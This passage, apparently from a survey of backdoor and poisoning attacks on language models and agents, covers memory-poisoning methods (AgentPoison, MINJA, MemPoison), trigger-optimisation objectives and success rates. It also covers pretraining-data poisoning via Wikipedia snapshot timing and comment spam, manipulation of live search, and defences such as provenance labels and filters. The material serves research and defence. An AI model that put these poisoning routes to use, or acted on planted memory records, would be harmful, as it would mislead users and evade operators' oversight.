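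A developer can, however, train a model to ignore commands in retrieved text. Phantom depends on such commands, and it was already weak on GPT-4. A literature search found no test of it on a 2026 model. An attacker with a fixed message could avoid commands, as the Halden agent does with a review that praises his kettles. But he would still have to make the retriever return the review only when a query contains the slogan.

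## Backdoors carried by an agent's memory and tool results

If the shop's assistant keeps notes on its conversations and searches them later, an attacker promoting Halden kettles can try to get his text into those notes by chatting with the assistant, so he may not need to post a review.

An agent's long-term memory is a store of records outside the model. After each session, the software saves a transcript, a summary or a few facts about the user. When a new request arrives, it fetches the records that match best and adds them to the prompt. This is much like RAG, except that the system writes the records itself, partly from what strangers tell it.

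### How poison outlasts the conversation

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe memory as a loop. Let $h_n$ be everything that happened in session $n$, and $M_n$ the memory afterwards. With $q_n$ as the request and $y_n$ as the output, each session runs

$$c_n = \rho(M_{n-1}, q_n), \qquad y_n = F(\theta, c_n, q_n), \qquad M_n = U(M_{n-1}, h_n)$$

$\rho$ fetches records and $U$ writes them. The weights $\theta$ have no session number because they stay the same across sessions. If poison gets into session 3, $U$ can save it in $M_3$, and $\rho$ can put it into the prompt of session 40, when the attacker is no longer involved. Replacing the model would remove the agent backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining, because it changes $\theta$, but it leaves the poisoned record in memory.

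Poisoned records can also multiply. If the agent acts on one in session 40, its account of that session may repeat the poison, and $U$ then saves a second copy.

An attacker can also reach an agent through its tools, which are software that the agent calls, such as an email reader or a web search. The output of these tools enters the agent's context. Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction to forward invoices to an outsider. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the instruction as a user preference might leak all later ones as well.

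### A trigger made for the retriever

Phantom starts with a trigger and searches for a passage that the retriever will return for it. This search failed for many of the trigger words its designers tried. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) searches for the trigger instead.

Some memory backdoors target agents that store past requests with their solutions and retrieve these pairs as demonstrations for new tasks. The attacker adds a few pairs in which the request contains the trigger and the solution contains a harmful action. A good trigger moves every request that contains it into the same otherwise empty region of the retriever's vector space. The poisoned pairs lie in that region too, so the retriever selects them as the nearest neighbours of a new request containing the trigger.

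To find such a trigger, the attacker takes sample requests $q_1, \dots, q_n$ and the centres $m_1, \dots, m_N$ of the clusters that ordinary requests form. He then minimises

$$-\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert E(q_j \oplus t) - m_i \rVert \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert E(q_j \oplus t) - \bar{e}_t \rVert$$

where $\bar{e}_t$ is the average vector of the triggered requests and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Large distances from the centres $m_i$ lower the total, and so do small distances from the average. Two further conditions require the trigger to produce the harmful action and to read fairly naturally.

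Chen and colleagues tested three agents, each with GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 3:

| Agent | Records in the store | Poisoned records | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver (driving) | 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% |
| ReAct (question answering) | 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% |
| EHRAgent (health records) | 700 | 2 | 0.29% |

The abstract claims an average attack success rate (ASR) above 80% at a poison rate below 0.1%, but the poison rate for EHRAgent was nearly three times that limit. The 80% figure matches a retrieval rate, the 81.2% of triggered requests in which every record the agent retrieved was poisoned. In those requests, the agent chose the harmful action 59.4% of the time. The end-to-end ASR, which counts harmful effects such as a collision, was 62.6%.

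Even 62.6% may be too high, because the measure seems to include ordinary mistakes. Chen and colleagues also tried BadChain's triggers on these agents. In one setting with Llama 3, BadChain's poisoned records filled all the places for only 1.2% of questions, and never produced the target action when they did. Its end-to-end ASR was still 45.1%, but that agent got 49% of questions wrong without any attack. AgentPoison scored 72.5% in the same setting, so it had a real effect, but probably a smaller one than the figure suggests.

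The paper reports an average accuracy loss of only 0.74% on clean tasks, which matches its results if cases where accuracy rose are counted as zero. The largest drop was four points.

AgentPoison needs few poisoned records, since a single one still gave an average retrieval rate of 62.0%. But the attacker must be able to write directly to the memory, and the trigger must appear in the victim's request. Because the search picks the trigger, it's unlikely to be a slogan that customers would type anyway.

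### Poisoning a memory by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that requires no write access to the agent's memory. The attacker sends queries like any other user, but the attack works only if the agent keeps one memory for all its users.

The attacker picks a term that victims will use, such as a patient number or product name. He then asks normal questions containing that term and adds text that leads the agent to reason toward a different patient or product. The agent saves its own reasoning. Over several rounds, the attacker shortens the added text until the saved record pairs an ordinary question with corrupted reasoning. When a victim asks something similar, the agent retrieves the record and follows its example.

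The chosen term works as a trigger, and the victim supplies it without the attacker's help. In the shopping test, requests for one product led the agent to another, which is what the Halden attacker wants.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on GPT-4 and GPT-4o in three agents that handled shopping, health records and quiz questions. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced the corrupted reasoning, and the ASR on victims' queries was 76.8%. The ASR ranged from 57.0% on one set of patient records to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o. Performance on other requests barely changed, except on the quiz questions, where accuracy dropped by ten points.

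These tests used small memories with a large share of poisoned records. For most targets, the attacker sent 15 attack queries and other users sent 50 ordinary ones. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the ASR on the patient records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It stayed above 80% on the other two datasets, so adding ordinary queries helps in some systems but not in others. A memory with thousands of records would be a harder test of the attack.

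### Memory that filters and rewrites

AgentPoison and MINJA assume that the agent stores records largely unchanged. Many newer memory systems instead have a language model pick out the important facts from a conversation and rewrite them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, identify three ways this breaks a backdoor. The model may drop a trigger that looks like noise, store the trigger and payload as separate records, or reword the trigger so that it no longer matches later requests.

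Their own attack combines the trigger and payload into one coherent statement. It searches for a trigger that resembles a name, because rewriting usually leaves names unchanged. Like AgentPoison, it also groups triggered texts together in the vector space. The search runs on a public retriever, so the attacker doesn't need access to the internals of the victim's retriever.

Wang and colleagues compared the attacks on a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent. Each memory started with 2,000 harmless records, and by default the attacker added one more in a single message. The table gives the range of ASRs across the three agents:

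| Storage | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stored unchanged | 43–72% | 6–45% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

Selective memory in LangMem and Mem0 nearly stopped the older attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those attacks, because AgentPoison wasn't designed to go through a chat and MINJA relies on planting many records. But the MemPoison trigger also failed completely on both systems when it was simply placed next to the payload, so the way the statement links the trigger to the payload matters.

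The access requirements of the three attacks differ as follows:

| | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the poison gets in | Direct write | Queries to an agent with shared memory | Chat with shared memory, or outside content that the victim's agent reads |
| What activates it | An optimised string | A term victims already use | An optimised, name-like string |
| Knowledge of the retriever | White-box, or a similar model | None | A similar public model |

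Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide the trigger in a web page or document that the victim asks the agent to summarise. In that case, the attacker would need to get the same agent to read two texts, one to plant the backdoor and one to activate it.

MemPoison also works on fairly recent models. Its ASR was 82 to 89% when six of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the answers and separate software decided what to store. The team then attacked Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant in which the model also decides what to store. The ASR was 100% with three of the models, 71% with GPT-5.4 and only 12% with Claude Opus 4.6, down from 88% in the earlier test. Claude let only 20% of the poisoning attempts into memory. A model that often follows a poisoned record in its prompt may still not save one, so letting such a model decide what to store may make the agent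 safer.

### What one poisoned tool result does later

Yang and colleagues measured how long poison from a tool keeps working. They gave an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The attacker's only step was to add malicious text to a single tool result, which five memory systems then handled in their usual way. The attack has no separate trigger, so it isn't quite a backdoor, but a backdoor would have to survive the same process.

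When all the tasks came from one domain, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 8 to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. Tuning the poisoned text to each system raised the range to 9 to 46%. Four of the systems saved the text almost every time, so most of the difference between systems arose after storage. Graphiti, for example, saved the text but retrieved it for only about a third of later tasks.

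Of the tasks in which the agent retrieved poisoned records, 18 to 40% involved records that the agent had written or altered after the original attack. With the tuned text, the share rose to 37 to 63%. An operator who finds and deletes the original record may therefore leave working copies behind.

A long history of harmless conversations weakened the attack. In tests that mixed the four domains, the team first filled the memory with about 48 old conversations. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and the rate fell to zero on Letta, which had been the most vulnerable system. On another system, Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs, and one success is enough if the attacker's goal is a single bank transfer.

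### Planning, memory and tools compared

*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts seven existing attacks into one framework and sorts them by the part of the agent each one corrupts. BadChain and BadAgent attack planning. PoisonedRAG, TrojanRAG and AgentPoison attack memory, which here includes document collections. AdvAgent and DemonAgent attack tools. The framework adds every plan, retrieved record and tool result to the context for the next step, so poison in one part can reach the others.

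The four tasks were answering questions, writing code, using websites and driving. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and several from Qwen and DeepSeek. Averaged over the attacks in each group, the ASRs were:

| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.58% | 77.97% | 60.28% |
| Claude | 10.43% | 54.82% | 23.07% |
| Gemini | 39.49% | 75.39% | 48.98% |
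| Qwen | 35.41% | 55.45% | 54.45% |
| DeepSeek | 27.84% | 38.91% | 42.20% |

The abstract describes the figures in the GPT row as "trigger persistence", but they are average success rates and don't measure how many steps or sessions a trigger survives.

These figures are also weak evidence that memory is the most vulnerable part of an agent. For the GPT models, the planning figure comes from BadChain alone. The tool figure is the average of about 88% for AdvAgent and 33% for DemonAgent, and AdvAgent's result is higher than the memory average. PoisonedRAG has no trigger and TrojanRAG changes the retriever's weights, so AgentPoison is the only inference-time backdoor in the memory group.

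The averages also leave out the web task, where the pattern differed. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, BadChain succeeded 97.4% of the time and none of the three memory attacks ever succeeded. On GPT-4o mini, no attack succeeded more than 9% of the time. Including this task would lower the average success rate of memory attacks on GPT from 78% to about 68%.

Feng and colleagues retested AgentPoison on newer models. On the three tasks other than web use, its attack success rate was 57 to 95% for GPT-5 mini and 28 to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an attacker who can write directly to memory still has a good chance of succeeding.

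### Controlling what enters memory

Separate memories for each user would stop MINJA in its basic form, because a stranger's queries would never reach the victim's records. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack an account, which is possible but much harder than opening one. Separate memories would not protect against poisoned emails and web pages, which the victim's own agent reads and may save.

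*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) recommends narrow rules about what an agent may store. For example, a shop assistant might record delivery preferences but nothing about the merits of kettles. Such a rule would block the Halden record, however innocently he phrased it. The paper also recommends that the agent treat outside content differently from a user's own statements when deciding what to save.

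Scanning each record for signs of an attack is less promising. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested the filter in his company's memory product. It caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections but none of 360 false memories, which were ordinary sentences containing a wrong fact, such as the number of playlists a user has. These made up 1.2% of the memory and cut its accuracy on a standard test from 85% to 30%. None had a trigger, but a backdoor whose payload is a plain false claim would be just as hard to catch, because a filter can't tell that a sentence is false without knowing the truth.

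Filters for odd-looking text also reduce accuracy on normal requests. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a strict perplexity filter cut MemPoison's attack success rate to 40%, but accuracy was only 71%. A looser setting kept accuracy at 86% but let the attack succeed 88% of the time.

### Labelling sources

A memory system can usually identify where a record came from, even if it can't evaluate the content. It can label each record as coming from the user, a web page or another agent, and rank records from trusted sources higher.

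*Forget to Improve* (2026) reports that, in one such design, about 80% of injections succeeded without the source term and none succeeded with it, whether the attacker planted two records or fifteen. But the design also marks down records that read like instructions and lets in outside records that don't, so a false statement of fact might get through.

Karunanidhi found a more basic problem. His system ranks records by a weighted sum of similarity $\sigma$ and source trust $r$, with weights $a$ and $b$. A trusted record outranks an untrusted one that is more similar to the request only if

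$$\Delta\sigma < \frac{b\,\Delta r}{a}$$

where $\Delta\sigma$ is the untrusted record's lead in similarity and $\Delta r$ the difference in trust. With the product's default weights, the right-hand side was 0.175. The false memories had gained 0.32 in similarity by imitating the users' questions, so the label made no measurable difference.

Raising the trust weight blocked the poisoned records. In a test where most untrusted records were harmless, accuracy under attack rose from 31.7% to 70.0%. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, no useful records reached the model in any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4.2%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved records may be untrusted, but he hasn't built this.

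Labels also have to stay attached when the agent rewrites what it has read. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that an agent's summary of a web page can look like the agent's own note, with no sign that it came from an untrusted source. The copies that Yang and colleagues found could end up unlabelled in the same way. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes passing the label on to anything derived from a record and taking the lower of two scores, one for the source and one for the content, so that a confident tone can't give a record more trust than its source deserves. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), the defence also stores the source in the platform's own data, outside the text that the model writes, and checks it before the agent takes a risky action.

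### Expiry and review before reuse

Deleting old records limits how long poison can last, but an attacker can work within that limit. Dong and colleagues argue that an attacker using MINJA could inject records just before the victim arrives, though they didn't test this. Selective forgetting did little against MemPoison, whose attack success rate was still 90% after 40 rounds of harmless conversation. Wang and colleagues explain that the attacker can make the poisoned record look important enough to keep. A fixed expiry date would avoid that problem, as long as copies keep the original's date, but it would also delete useful records that the memory is meant to keep for a long time.

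A system can also check records when it retrieves them. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* describes A-MemGuard as looking for disagreement between an agent's different lines of reasoning. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a related defence that answers from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. Either defence might catch one bad record among several good ones. Chen and colleagues argue that separate answers would hardly help against AgentPoison, because its poisoned records often make up all the retrieved results, so the answers would agree.

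Asking another model to review the text gives mixed results. Dong and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could detect MINJA's queries. When the prompt described the attack's method, GPT-4o caught 261 of 270 attacks on the health-record agent but none of the 225 on the other two agents. When the prompt asked it to flag anything risky, it caught 244 of the 270 and 82 of the 225, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on one set of patient records.

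## Cost, reach and lifespan of each kind of attack

In the MemPoison tests, one chat message was enough to poison an agent's memory, while the agentic backdoor in pretraining took about 500,000 documents. These numbers measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the memory attack is vastly easier.

### Why poison counts aren't comparable

A model usually trains on a poisoned document only once or a few times. Each pass changes the weights slightly, and the backdoor appears only after enough of these changes add up. A retrieved document doesn't need to change the weights, because it is added to the model's input whenever the retriever returns it, so one copy can affect any number of answers.

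Poison rates are just as hard to compare. In the main PoisonedRAG test, Zou and colleagues targeted ten questions at a time, with 50 planted texts among 2,681,468 clean ones, a rate of about 0.0019%. A model trained on data with that poison rate would learn almost entirely from clean text, but the model in the RAG system often read only planted texts because the retriever selected them.

The texts also differ in length and purpose. The gibberish documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while a PoisonedRAG text is a question followed by about 30 words. Both counts of poisoned texts include only those already in the training set or document collection, not the attempts that failed to get in.

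### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker can get text into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption with two methods.

In the first method, split-view poisoning, the attacker buys expired domains that appear in a dataset that lists web addresses instead of storing the content. At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of the captioned images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The team bought some expired domains, logged the requests for six months, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

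The $60 figure applies to poisoning image collections, not language models. Much of the text used to train language models comes from archives that distribute the text itself, such as Wikipedia's snapshots and Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. An attacker who buys a domain after an archive has copied its pages can't change that copy.

The second method, frontrunning, works on Wikipedia. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but training datasets use periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained at the moment of copying. The English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a predictable order over nearly a day. An attacker could estimate the copying time $t_i$ of article $i$ from the start time $t_0$ and the previous snapshot:

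$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

The predicted snapshot time was usually accurate to within about 30 minutes. The attacker makes an edit shortly before that time and hopes that nobody reverts it before the snapshot is taken. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. If the snapshot includes the edit, a later reversion doesn't remove it from that snapshot.

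Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They based the estimate on 18 months of edit records and made no edits themselves. They were deliberately cautious, counting any edit that might have been too late as too late.

It's easy to misread this number. The calculation assumes one edit to every article and averages the chance that each edit gets into the snapshot. An attacker would have to edit millions of articles within about a day to poison 6.5% of them, and the team accepts that rate limits and bans would stop him. The figure is more useful as a success rate per edit. At 6.5%, getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would take

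$$250 / 0.065 \approx 3{,}850$$

well-timed edits. That is still a lot of vandalism for one day, but an attacker could spread it over several snapshots or pick articles that few people watch. On 35 other Wikipedias, the rate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller sites were often easier targets because their snapshots took less time and followed a more predictable schedule.

Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern training set. Souly and colleagues convert the 6.5% of Wikipedia into about 0.27% of the tokens in Dolma, an open pretraining dataset, which implies that Wikipedia makes up about 4% of Dolma. In Dolma 3, a later version, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents, so 6.5% of it would be about 0.004%. Shares of tokens and documents aren't directly comparable, but 0.27% still looks far too high for Dolma 3.

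Carlini and colleagues checked two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them through expired domains and found none. They also reported the snapshot problem to Wikimedia, so the 6.5% figure applies to the procedure in 2022 and may no longer hold.

### How many comments reach a training set

An attacker who wants to reach the rest of the web can post comments on other people's pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Victoria Graf and colleagues, July 2026) estimates how many such comments would survive into training data. Its method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities: that a page has comments, that the text-extraction software keeps them, and that the page passes the filters developers use to clean their data.

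Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments with their own in offline copies of the pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters came from Dolma 3 and removed pages for reasons such as odd formatting, the wrong language or low quality. Only 5.5% of the pages passed. The result is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

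or 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 random pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

Most of those attempts would end as soon as the attacker's software found no comment box. The number of comments he has to post is much lower:

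$$250 / (0.719 \times 0.055) \approx 6{,}300$$

In the same way, 500,000 documents would take about 12.6 million comments.

These figures are probably too favourable to the attacker. The 3.4% includes pages that require an account to comment. In a larger count by the same team, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments allowed posting without one. If the attacker can use only those pages, the overall rate falls to about 0.03%, and he has to try roughly 820,000 pages. The simulation also leaves out spam filters and moderators, and it assumes that the crawler visits the page after the comment appears. Other developers may use stricter or looser filters than Dolma 3's.

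The target of 250 documents also comes from a different kind of poison, gibberish documents that contained 420,000 tokens in total. Graf and colleagues planted comments of about 38 words each, so 250 of them contain fewer than 10,000 words.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which can destroy a backdoor. When Graf and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, gibberish survived in only 1.2% of the documents, while plain claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%. Harmful answers survived in 70.0%, but their trigger survived in only 6.7%. A trigger made of ordinary words might survive more often than the artificial one in this test.

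Rewording a comment does little to help it survive the filters. The team had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, and survival didn't rise significantly. This makes sense because the filters score the whole page, and the comment is only a small part of it. Buying advertisements doesn't work either, because they usually load only after the crawler has copied the page. The team found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages.

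Poison that gets into the training data may still do little, because fine-tuning on clean data removed most of its effect in the team's larger models. In the 1.3B model, no effect remained when the poison lacked question-and-answer labels, as most real comments do.

### Getting into a live search index

An attack through web search works only if a search engine finds the attacker's page, indexes it and ranks it highly for the user's question, and the assistant then relies on it. The model doesn't have to be trained on the page, so the page doesn't have to pass the filters used for training datasets such as Dolma.

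In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes how he got both systems to tell people that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), he spent 20 minutes writing a false article for his own website. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Claude did not.

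Germain's attack took one page and one day, far less than 6,300 comments and a wait for the next model. But he chose a subject that can't have had much competition. A page recommending Halden kettles would compete with every shop and review site that sells or tests them. His test also produced a single success, so it gives no success rate to compare with HALFLIFE's 0.13%.

It wasn't a backdoor either, since the false claim appeared without any trigger. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put a Phantom passage on a public website, but the attacker would have to optimise it for a search engine whose ranking system they can't inspect. Phantom passages also mostly failed on retrievers they weren't made for. Live search is therefore an easy route for false claims, but there is much less evidence that it works for backdoors.

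### How the number of texts grows

PoisonedRAG needs new texts for every question. With five texts each, $M$ questions take

$$N = 5M$$

texts, so 100 questions take 500 texts and 10,000 questions take 50,000. The attacker passes the 250 documents of the gibberish backdoor at 50 questions and the 500,000 of the agentic backdoor at 100,000 questions. A Phantom passage stays at one text however many questions contain the trigger. The number of documents for a backdoor in the weights doesn't grow with the number of questions either.

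A backdoor doesn't necessarily reach more people than poisoned reviews, though. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages about kettles, and 1% contain the Halden slogan. A backdoor that works every time the slogan appears would affect 100 of them. If 5% of the messages are about which kettle is best for a small kitchen, five reviews aimed at that question could affect 500. An advertiser may gain more by influencing the answer to one popular question than by planting a backdoor that works on any question but is rarely triggered.

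The attacker's work also depends on how many systems he targets. If ten shops keep separate document collections, he has to plant his passage ten times, and he may have to optimise it again for each retriever. If all ten use the same backdoored model, he needs no extra poison. Poisoned web pages fall between these two cases, because several assistants may search the same web but rank its pages differently.

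### Are attacks without training cheaper?

Chaudhari and colleagues say an advantage of Phantom is that the attacker gains control "without requiring model training or fine-tuning". Such attacks would therefore seem to need fewer resources.

Attacks that need no training are often cheaper for the attacker than training a backdoored model and handing it to the victim. An attacker who trains a model pays for the training, though not always much, since BadEdit took about two minutes. Avoiding training doesn't save the attacker this expense when the alternative is poisoning public pretraining data, because the developer collects the data and pays for the computers. The attacker only has to write the poison and deliver it.

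An attacker may want to test the attack first by training a small model, which costs money. The 1.3B-parameter model in the HALFLIFE paper took about nine hours to train on four nodes of Nvidia H100 chips. But a test on a small model doesn't reliably predict how the attack will work on a large one, and the attack doesn't require it.

Attacks without training can also use a fair amount of computing, though the black-box version of PoisonedRAG uses a negligible amount. Its 500 texts took about 810 calls to GPT-4, and joining each passage to its question took almost no time. The white-box version needed another 26 seconds per text, or about 3.6 hours if the texts are processed one at a time. Phantom requires one or two gradient searches. Chaudhari and colleagues shortened the second, against the language model, by changing several tokens at once, and it succeeded in as few as 4 to 16 rounds.

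Gaining access can be much harder than doing the computation. Anyone can post a shop review, but planting text in a company's private documents may require an insider, and reaching files on someone's own computer may require a successful spam email. Zou and colleagues argue that compromising a model from a company like Meta or Google would be hard. Breaking into the company surely would be hard, but an attacker who poisons public web pages doesn't need to break in. They also cite the 6.5% estimate to show that an attacker could plant text in a RAG system through Wikipedia. That estimate applies only to systems that use the Wikipedia snapshots. A system that reads the live site would lose the planted text once an editor reverted it and the index updated.

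The clearest advantage of poisoning retrieved text is quick feedback. Germain could check the result the next day and rewrite his page if it had failed. Someone who poisons pretraining data may wait months for a model trained on it. If the trigger then does nothing, the attacker can't tell whether a filter removed the poison, the model never learned it, or post-training erased it.

### The routes side by side

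The table compares the routes as researchers have tested them. The retrieval column includes PoisonedRAG and Germain's web page for comparison, although neither is a backdoor.

| | Pretraining data | Fine-tuning data | Altered model | Prompt | Retrieved documents | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pages that crawlers copy | The developer's training examples | A copy of the model and a victim who adopts it | The system's prompt | The collection or the open web | Direct write, shared memory or content the agent reads |
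| Poisoned texts | 250 to 500,000 | Dozens to thousands | 15 samples for BadEdit | One instruction or several examples | One per trigger, or five per question | 1 to about 20 records |
| Attacker's computing | Little, apart from rehearsals | Little, apart from rehearsals | Minutes to a full training run | Almost none | Almost none to a gradient search | Almost none to a gradient search |
| Delay | Probably months | Until the next fine-tuning run | Until the victim adopts it | Almost none | Until indexing; a day in Germain's test | Until a later request retrieves it |
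| Users reached | All users of the model | All users of the tuned model | All users of that copy | All users of that assistant | Users of systems that search the source | One user, or everyone sharing the memory |
| Lifespan | Until retraining removes it or the model retires | Until retraining removes it or the model retires | As long as the copy stays in use | Until someone edits the prompt | Until the text disappears or ranks too low | Until the records and their copies disappear |
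| Reversal | Hard: retrain or replace the model | Moderate: tune a clean model again | Easy with a trusted original | Easy: restore the prompt | Easy once the operator finds the text | Harder if the agent has made copies |

"Users reached" means the people who could encounter the backdoor. Far fewer will ever type the trigger, and if the trigger is a rare string, the number may be close to zero unless the attacker also plants it.

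Retiring a model ends a backdoor in its weights, but the poisoned data can outlast the model. A developer who trains the next model on the same Wikipedia snapshot will include the same poisoned edits. People also keep downloading old datasets. Carlini and colleagues counted at least 29 downloads a month of one image dataset that was over four years old.

A poisoned document is easier to remove if the operator controls the collection. The shop can delete a Halden review from its own site and update the index. If the text is on the attacker's website, the shop can only block that site from its assistant's searches, and other assistants may still retrieve the text.

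## Finding and removing a backdoor in the weights

A developer who suspects a backdoor has to search billions of weights without knowing the trigger. Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. On terminal tasks without the trigger, the 4B agents that Hu and colleagues backdoored got the first token of the command right 67.2% of the time, slightly more often than an agent trained without poisoned data (64.6%).

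Trying every possible trigger isn't practical either. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, allows

$$32{,}000^3 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{13}$$

triggers of three tokens. At a million tries per second, that would take about a year, and the tester would still have to recognise the payload when it appeared. Every practical defence therefore looks for some side effect of the backdoor, either in the training data, in the model or in the requests that users send.

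### Filtering the training data

The obvious defence is to keep poisoned text out of the training data. Developers can filter for odd strings, fake chat logs or suspicious commands, and check where each text came from. Both methods require access to the training data, so they don't help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning that they must catch almost every poisoned document, because so few are enough. Suppose the attacker plants $N$ documents and the backdoor needs at least $m$ of them. A filter with recall $r$ stops the attack only if

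$$N(1-r) < m, \quad \text{that is,} \quad r > 1 - \frac{m}{N}$$

A filter needs near-perfect recall only if the attacker can plant far more poison than the attack requires. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. If the attacker plants 250, a filter that catches 60% leaves 100, and the attack fails. If the attacker plants 25,000, the filter has to catch 99.6% to leave 100.

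The filter also has to avoid removing clean documents. At about 1,000 tokens per document, a corpus of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million documents. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of them removes 2.6 million clean documents to catch a few hundred poisoned ones.

A defender can miss more of the poison when the backdoor is agentic. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison for the rare-string trigger from 0.1% to 0.01% of the 4B model's training data, as a filter that catches 90% of it would, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 20.0% to 0.8%. These were single training runs, but they suggest that an imperfect filter could still ruin an attack with a complicated payload.

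The poison is hard to recognise because declarations read like dull documentation and the "Sure" examples contain no harmful answers. Checking where text came from avoids having to judge its content, and Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. But trusted sources can carry poison too, for example when a Wikipedia snapshot is taken before editors revert a malicious edit.

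### Looking for outliers during training

If poison gets past the filter, the model may process it differently from clean text. Two older methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for such differences in the model's internal representations, the vectors it computes for each training example. Both methods need the training data and a model already trained on it, so in practice the developer trains once, removes the suspicious examples and trains again.

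Spectral signatures come from research on image classifiers. Let $h_i$ be the representation of example $i$, $\mu$ the average over all examples with the same label, and $v$ the direction in which those examples vary most. Each example gets the score

$$s_i = \big((h_i - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

and the developer removes the examples with the highest scores. Activation clustering instead splits the examples with each label into two groups. A small group that lies well apart from the rest is suspect.

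Both methods need enough poison to affect the statistics. Suppose clean examples have a variance of 1 in some direction, and poisoned ones, a share $\varepsilon$ of the total, lie a distance $\delta$ away with the same spread. The overall variance in that direction is then

$$1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2$$

With $\delta = 10$ and 10% poison, the variance rises to 10, and $v$ will probably point straight at the poison. At 2% poison, the variance is still about 3. But poison made up only 0.00016% of the training text for the 13B model of Souly and colleagues, which gives a variance of 1.00016. The direction of greatest variance would then reflect topic or language more than the poison. Pretraining text also has no labels to group it by. These methods make more sense for a fine-tuning dataset, where an attacker may control a few percent of the examples.

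Some recent evidence suggests that triggers leave detectable traces inside language models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1B and 8B parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, and some of those features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, the researchers already knew the trigger, so they knew which prompts to compare.

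A trigger can also make a harmful request look harmless. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding the trigger to a harmful request moved its internal representation close to those of harmless requests. A search for unusual representations could easily miss such requests.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Someone who downloads a finished model can try to work out the trigger from the model itself. This is fairly simple for a classifier with ten labels. For each label, the tester searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the model choose that label every time. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, a backdoor probably targets that label. A language model has no short list of outputs to go through, so the tester needs a better starting point for the search.

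*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that looks for a backdoor's trigger in text the model has memorized. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then makes up a message, and backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different text-generation settings and collects the strings that recur.

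It then tests pieces of those strings as possible triggers. For each candidate $x$, it calculates an average over a set $P$ of ordinary prompts:

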